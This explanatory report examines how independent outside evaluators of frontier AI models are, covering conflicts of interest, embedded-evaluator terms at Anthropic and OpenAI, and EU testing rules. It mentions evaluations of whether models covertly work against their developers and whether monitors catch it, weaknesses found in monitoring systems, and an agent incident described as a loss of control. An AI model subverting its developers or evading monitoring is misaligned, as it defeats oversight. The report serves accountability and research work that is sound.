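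Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI run on public money and don't need developers' fees to survive, but their governments have other interests. Britain signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore uses of their AI in public services. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* described talks in 2026 about OpenAI giving the US government some of its shares, with no terms yet settled. If the deal went through, CAISI would be testing models from a company its own government partly owned.

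### Testers that are also investors, partners or takeover targets

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team spent several weeks testing the model and judged its safety profile one of the strongest among OpenAI's models. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Its testers had good reason to search hard, because any flaw they missed would harm Microsoft's customers. But the company had much less reason to publish a serious flaw than to tell OpenAI about it privately. So the favourable verdict is better evidence that Microsoft was willing to sell the model than that its testers found nothing alarming.

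Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work and also has other business with it. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it thinks that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR describes that relationship as promoting businesses' adoption of Anthropic's tools.

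The fee alone is unlikely to make Accenture dependent on Anthropic, because Accenture is so large. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, compared with annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Small nonprofits can't absorb the loss of a client so easily. The joint business is a greater concern, because a damaging report could discourage the customers Accenture is trying to win for Anthropic's products. Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known precedent, the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

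Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the internal workings of models, has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. A senior OpenAI executive reportedly proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, when it had been valued at $1.25 billion in February, or finding some other commercial arrangement. The companies did not agree on a sale. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

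Goodfire's managers reportedly thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. Their refusal of OpenAI's offer suggests that OpenAI did not control them through money, but it could make another offer, and a public quarrel would make that less likely. Selling to several developers also gives Goodfire a reason to keep them all happy. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* describes similar reported talks with Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor that had already worked with OpenAI. Readers might still take an auditor for an outsider during such talks, though they would know to treat it as part of the developer after a purchase.

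### The evaluators' open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of evaluators and researchers published their own terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They call on every leading AI company to bring in evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, an organisation that embeds its staff in an AI company

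- should not belong to such companies or be under their governance;
- should have no other significant commercial business with them;
- should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The signatories also want evaluators to keep editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues even if the findings embarrass the company. They recommend using several evaluation organisations that are free to say where they disagree.

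The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work underlying modern AI, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Transluce, and staff of METR and SecureBio also signed. All of them signed as individuals, but some work for organisations that could gain contracts or influence if companies had to hire several evaluators and exclude consultancies with other business. That interest is relevant, but it doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

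The conditions allow a developer to pay for an evaluation if the fee doesn't depend on the result, so Apollo's policy is compatible with them. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, unless its partnership with Anthropic is too small to count as "significant", which the letter doesn't define. A company negotiating its sale to a developer would meet the ownership condition until the sale went through.

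NPR asked Anthropic and Accenture about the potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond. Accenture gave the closest thing to a public reply by referring NPR to the two companies' press releases, which do not mention the conflict.

### Evidence from pollution, medicine and bonds

Researchers in other fields have measured what happens when the subject of a test pays for it. The strongest study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One continued as before. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central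 pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also based part of the auditors' pay on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limits. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. Factories audited under the new system also reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money.

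Medicine has more studies, but their designs are weaker. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the Cochrane medical evidence network. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had no industry sponsor. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

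Standard checks of study quality did not explain this gap. The sponsored studies did better on one of them, which was whether participants and researchers were kept from knowing who was getting which treatment. The bias may come from choices these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of its rival, or from decisions about which results to publish. The companies may also sponsor studies mainly of products they have good reason to think will work, which would produce a gap without any bias.

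A change in who paid for credit ratings created a natural experiment. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred mainly among bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had most to gain from rating generously.

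### What carries over to AI

All three bodies of evidence suggest that results tend to suit whoever is paying. It would be surprising if AI evaluators were immune. But readers can't use the size of the effect in Gujarat or in bond ratings to estimate how far to discount an AI evaluation, because the conditions differ too much.

The Gujarat auditors reported a number that another technician could measure again. A null result from an AI red team is harder to repeat, which might make bias easier to hide. On the other hand, an AI evaluator usually publishes under its own name for readers who follow the field closely, and many of its staff chose the work because they worry about AI. A good evaluator also has some bargaining power, because AI developers have only a few dozen organisations to choose from, and fewer with the right specialism, while the factories had many auditors. But the evaluator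 has very few potential clients, so losing one is more serious.

The drug studies are the closest parallel to the choice of questions in an AI evaluation. A developer that can steer an evaluator towards tests the model will pass doesn't need to influence the scoring. A reader who checks only whether the evaluator ran its tests properly would miss this, just as the standard checks in medicine did.

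No published study appears to have directly measured how such ties affect AI evaluators, for example by comparing paid and unpaid teams on the same model. SecureBio's criticism of GPT-5.5 and Apollo's refusal to vouch for Claude Opus 4.6 show that paid evaluators can report conclusions that developers don't welcome, but not how often others kept quiet. Researchers could test the effect fairly using models that contain planted behaviours, like those in *AuditBench*. They could give all teams the same models and time, tell only some of them that the developer would choose the next contractor after reading the reports, and count what each group found and reported.

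### Rewards for alarming findings

Evaluators can also gain from bad news. A report that a model is dangerous attracts far more attention from journalists, donors and officials than a report that a model behaved well. METR describes its mission partly as giving early warning that humanity could lose control of AI, and people who share that fear are more likely to fund it. SecureBio's outbreak-detection work seems more urgent if AI models can help someone start an epidemic. Companies that sell tests benefit when customers believe models need more testing.

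It is hard to tell whether METR's warnings attracted its funding. METR received $71 million in the six months before it published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August 2026, so that report can't have attracted the money. Earlier warnings may have, or donors may have given because they noticed how quickly the models were improving.

This kind of pressure raises the false alarm rate. In the earlier example, 69% of the strong team's alarms were correct when it wrongly accused one in ten harmless models. If rewards for raising alarms led it to wrongly accuse one in five harmless models, only 53% would be correct. The danger is greatest in contrived scenarios about a model's motives, where the evaluator decides what counts as scheming.

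Pressure from a developer and pressure from donors don't reliably cancel out. An evaluator might avoid an awkward question to please the developer and exaggerate a minor result to please its donors, producing a report that misses the main hazard and overstates another. Developers also have mixed interests, because evidence that a model is exceptionally good at hacking can advertise its abilities.

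### What the remedies remove and leave

| Remedy | What it removes or weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the ties | Every tie itself |
| Cooling-off periods | Recent or expected jobs with the developer | Payment, other business, access |
| Random assignment | The developer's choice of a lenient evaluator | Other business, credits, access |
| Pooled funds | Direct payment by one developer | The contributors' shared interests, access |
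| Philanthropic money | Payment by developers | Credits, donors' preferences, access |
| Public money | Payment by developers | The government's own interests, and access unless the law guarantees it |

Disclosure takes the least effort of any remedy and is the easiest to demand now. It lets readers compare a paid evaluation with an unpaid one and ask about ties omitted from a press release. But a reader who learns that an evaluator has other business with a developer still can't tell how the report would have differed without that business. Disclosure is most useful when it is specific. For example, an evaluator that received free credits can disclose the amount, what the credits paid for and whether the developer could withdraw them, rather than only that it received them.

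A cooling-off period stops people from testing a company they have recently left, or from joining one they have recently tested. It would deprive a small field of some of its best testers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Apollo's rule is a reasonable compromise because it excludes people only from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest, though it doesn't cover friendships or hopes of a job.

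Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating evaluators after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires of listed companies' auditors. Rotation limits how long one relationship can last, but a newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. The Hugging Face investigators took until their sixth day to understand some of the agents' main activities. To protect trade secrets, developers are considering a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This could work against rotation, and an evaluation firm with a single client could find it very hard to criticise that client.

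Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing the evaluator most likely to be lenient. Evaluators would have to be assigned within their specialisms, because a virologist can't replace a hacking specialist. Somebody would also need the authority to impose an evaluator on a developer. The Gujarat researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had that power. The repeat measurements would be easier to copy. If the developer agreed, a second team could retest a random sample of the first team's work on a saved version of the model.

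Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a pooled fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 would bring in about $10 million to $50 million per company. Even $10 million would cover the computing for 25 investigations the size of METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money.

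The fund would make it harder for one developer to punish an evaluator by withholding a contract. But the companies share some interests, such as avoiding a finding that would bring stricter rules for all of them. If contributions are voluntary, they can also threaten to withdraw together. A mandatory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, and the people who choose the evaluators should not work for the contributors.

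Philanthropy already lets METR refuse fees. Koivula and Tlaie consider such money unpredictable and too scarce to support the whole field, although METR's recent growth suggests this is less true for the field's most prominent evaluator. An unpaid evaluator may still accept terms that influence its wording. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Public money is steadier, though it can tie the evaluator to a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed.

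Evaluators depend on AI companies for access as well as money. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this dependence led to short testing windows and restricted connections. SecureBio, for example, could do little about its limited time with GPT-6 Astra, and more funding would not have helped. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing and that SecureBio got four.

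A developer could reduce this dependence by signing a contract that guarantees an evaluator access to its next several models, whatever the evaluator finds in the first. The evaluator would then risk much less by publishing an unwelcome result. A legal right to test would go further, because the developer could not wait for the contract to expire and choose a more agreeable evaluator.

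## What terms have outside evaluators been given inside Anthropic and OpenAI?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The terms differ so much that a null result at one company may deserve far more weight than the same result at the other.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the progress of its models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, he made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Reuters quotes him as saying the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

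Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It also wanted evaluators and AI companies to agree on scope and access before testing, and companies to be able to protect sensitive information.

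Both pledges went well beyond the terms evaluators were used to. METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and its raw reasoning, and answered questions about risk in writing. METR had only those answers to rely on for much of what happened inside the company.

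In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research called the pledges a good first step. It warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

### The dispute over publication

Within a month, the companies and the evaluators were arguing about who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

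The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators, but this might make other employees less willing to speak to them. Some contracts already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to one that Reuters saw.

Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

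Trade secrets are hard to separate from evidence about risk. Anthropic, for example, treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but an evaluator might need them to judge how fast a model's abilities are growing. A company can therefore have an honest reason to redact the information that readers most need.

A developer can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the report had lost nothing important to its conclusions. But they acknowledged that while drafting and editing it, they had considered whether it might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Few evaluators admit to considering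 this, and readers could not have detected it from the report's wording.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them. It would rather show the evidence to outsiders, who can then publish reasoned conclusions. Reuters describes three tiers of access that the company is developing.

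| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may dispute the redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This could matter more than access to any particular database, because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down.

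Anthropic does not give the team access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Most companies would withhold customer data and privileged information from many of their own employees. The lack of architectural details is a more serious gap for an evaluator, because a model's design can affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

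METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it may say so publicly without revealing the content. In return, binding agreements restrict what the METR team may do with what it learns, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the six team members from taking a puzzling result to a colleague with the right expertise.

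SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the first tier even though it had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that evaluators it knows decide what to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and rights after this review.

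Faculty, the Accenture business whose ties to Anthropic raised questions about its independence, is to test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic hasn't put Faculty in a named tier, but says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

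METR has since published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated research and development (5 November). It had already reviewed earlier Anthropic reports from outside the company, beginning in October 2025, so the fact that it published these two doesn't show what the new access has added.

### OpenAI's four agreements

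OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that same week, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

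The table compares the four agreements. It draws on the announcements that the Substack writer thezvi quotes at length, with details from Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A dash marks a term missing from those sources. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
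|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own tests miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do a model's internals reveal about faults during training? |
| Team size | Six | — | — | — |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | — |
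| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the alignment tests, their results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Interviewees | OpenAI approves them in advance | — | OpenAI approves them in advance | — |
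| Publication | Two reports | Findings | Findings, except on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings as the work proceeds |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

Apollo's work follows the design it had proposed in September, in which evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific claims. It will test four of them:

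- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims this specific show readers what the team was looking for and which hazards it may have left out.

METR has more freedom within a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and design new experiments, but only for one training run. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but have not settled its scope. One employee each from METR and Redwood had already found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise that METR reported on 22 October. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Narrow access can evidently produce useful findings, as long as the team is looking for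 specific faults that it can demonstrate.

Goodfire's agreement is closest to ordinary contract work. The company will use its own tools to monitor training and help OpenAI correct undesired behaviour, and it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't take Goodfire's silence about a hazard to mean that it looked and found nothing, because nobody has asked it to publish everything it finds.

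### What an employee tells Apollo

Apollo may not freely publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it confirms it independently, for instance from system logs it has permission to read. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

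The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. Because Apollo can disclose a refusal, OpenAI can't suppress a statement in secret. But readers of the report may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, not what it was.

Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive discussion. An employee with a complaint about a manager therefore can't take it to Apollo confidentially. This reduces the detection probability, because Apollo may never hear about the problem.

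### METR's October proposals

In October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. It also proposed a broad assessment of alignment to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quotes METR as wanting code and infrastructure access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including access to training code. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

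| METR's proposal | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Private staff interviews | Staff may share information with the team as with a colleague | OpenAI approves the people Apollo and Transluce interview |
| Prompt publication | No veto; Reuters mentions no deadline for redactions | Assessors publish after OpenAI's redactions |
| Openness about access | METR will describe the limits in its report | Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess |
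| Openness about redactions | METR may dispute them publicly | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| An employee's access to code and infrastructure | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, without model architecture | For METR, material from one training run |
| A broad survey of misalignment | METR may report on risks, incidents and practices | METR examines one run |

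Anthropic's terms come fairly close to the proposals, though freedom to share information is not quite the same as a right to interview people in private. OpenAI's terms come closest on openness, at least for Apollo, and fall furthest short on breadth. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the survey METR had proposed.

METR would itself benefit from better access, but anyone deciding whether to believe a null result would ask whom the team was free to question and what the company removed.

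### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared their position to that of an "employee" who has no Slack and can talk only to approved colleagues. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

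thezvi makes a further criticism, that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices under its agreement there. An evaluator that studies only models could give OpenAI's latest one a good report in a month when the company was ignoring its own rules.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important and timely safety claims. This fairly defends the programme as a set of focused studies, and thezvi, though critical, calls the four organisations good choices and is glad the work is happening.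 But Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees don't need the company's permission each time they talk to a colleague.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a different criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

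He is right that six people can't review everything, but METR couldn't easily send many more. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so the team at Anthropic is at least 12% of them. Six people can still do much more than METR has managed on earlier visits. If Apollo's six assessors work full-time at OpenAI for four months, they will put in about 500 working days, compared with the 18 that the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had between them.

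Both companies have kept the right to choose their evaluators. Anthropic decides who enters which tier, and OpenAI chose all four of its assessors. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's findings, but that promise doesn't oblige it to invite METR back.

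### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators gain little from access to employees who are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.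 He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers said in a published letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gives a different account. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October the company's research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In their full statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that the dismissals had anything to do with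 raising safety concerns and said they remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or with whom, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, but its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. If OpenAI's account is true, the company may have been enforcing the confidentiality that lets it admit outsiders at all. But its staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so a cautious employee would avoid telling an assessor anything a manager might later object to.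 Clear written rules on what employees may tell assessors would help both sides.

### What the terms do to the reporting probability

The right to reveal that a company has withheld a finding can be nearly as useful to readers as the right to publish it. Suppose developers suppress half of the findings of the strong team from the earlier example, which finds 180 of the 200 hazards among 1,000 models. If readers can't tell that anything was suppressed, a model whose report contains no warning has a 12.1% chance of being hazardous. If the team adds a notice whenever a developer suppresses a finding, and only then, a report with neither a warning nor a notice must be about one of the 20 hazardous models the team missed or one of the 800 harmless ones. The chance then falls to 2.4%, the same as with full reporting.

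This would not work if notices were routine. Suppose that half of all reports, whatever the model, carry the same notice because of ordinary trade secrets. Of the reports with a notice and no warning, 90 would then cover models with suppressed findings, 10 would cover models whose hazard the team missed, and 400 would cover harmless models. The chance that such a model is hazardous would be 100 in 500, or 20%, the same as the reader's estimate before the test. A notice therefore needs to indicate whether the missing material affects the conclusions. METR's right to dispute redactions at Anthropic and Apollo's right to explain them at OpenAI both allow the evaluator to provide that information.

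METR's agreement with Anthropic should make it the most likely of these evaluators to report what it finds, though it may still soften its wording to protect the relationship. Apollo should be reasonably likely to report facts it can establish from records, and less likely to report what it hears only from staff. Whether SecureBio reports a finding depends on Anthropic's approval. Transluce's agreement bars it from reporting findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model.

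Readers of the coming reports can check several things:

- whether a report that the company or the evaluator announced in advance has appeared, and how long after the work ended;
- which requests for data, experiments or interviews the company refused;
- which redactions the evaluator considers important, and which attestations the company declined to give;
- whether the company chose the interviewees or attended the interviews;
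- what the evaluator changed, other than redactions, after the company read the draft.

In a statement in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said of its work at Anthropic, "Our report will openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work." Apollo has committed to two reports and to listing the questions it couldn't assess, so readers will know if either report is missing.

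## What minimum conditions do standards and laws set for outside testing?

Anthropic and OpenAI settled their terms with each evaluator separately, and an evaluator less prominent than METR might not get terms as good. General rules would leave less to bargaining. Regulators, evaluators and developers have each written some, but most are voluntary, and each group has a stake in what they say.

### The EU's Code of Practice

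The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a way to meet these duties. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but the Act is binding. Its duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies for breaking them followed a year later. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

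Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the conditions for testing, whether the developer's own staff or outsiders do it. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. The Code gives three indicative qualifications, any one of which can count:

- a relevant PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed a published test for the risk that has passed peer review or is in wide use;
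- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from a related field.

These requirements are easier to meet than the EU's rules for testers of banks, and the allowance for new fields lets capable newcomers qualify. But someone with a doctorate in virology would meet them without any evidence that they can elicit a model's knowledge. The Code sets stricter requirements for outside evaluators, who need experience in testing models as well as significant expertise in the risk. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information they receive.

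The Commission is still working out what this means. In June 2026 its AI Office, which oversees these rules, published a *Call for participants* (European Commission, 2026) for a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The Office planned to choose participants partly for their experience of running evaluations, so some of them would probably have to meet the requirements they were advising on.

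### Time, resources and "appropriate" access

Under the Code, a testing team must have enough time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time it needs depends on the risk, the method and the method's novelty. The Code's example, at least 20 business days, "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", but a developer that allows less doesn't automatically break its commitment.

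The team must also have adequate computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. It needs adequate staff too, but for staffing the developer may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance, which an evaluator that wants the contract has an obvious reason to give.

The requirement on access is harder to pin down. A team must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, output probabilities, written reasoning and gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. The Code also lists access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and it allows for three kinds of method:

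- best practice, which developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk;
- the state of the art, which is the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice;
- more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art.

Developers themselves determine the first kind by what they accept. If they all accepted that prompts and a helpful-only model were the best way to test for biological risk, a developer that provided these could argue that its access was appropriate, even if leading researchers wanted to read the model's activations.

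Another clause weakens that argument, because Appendix 3 requires elicitation to be at least state-of-the-art and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to achieve this. Access must be adequate for the tests the appendix describes, so an outside team that can't fine-tune a model has good grounds to complain when fine-tuning is the best way to bring out the ability being tested. The experiments on unlearned models would support its complaint, since altering the model recovered far more hidden knowledge than prompting did.

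The Code also requires a team's elicitation to be at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart proposed a slightly stricter standard, that the team must be better than the attackers. The Code's requirement is still demanding if the developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model as they like.

Developers may not store or analyse what an evaluator sends to the model, or what comes back, without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise they could train the model to do well on those questions, and the next test would overstate its safety.

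### Who counts as independent, and when a developer may go without

An independent evaluator under the Code has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, protected by contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

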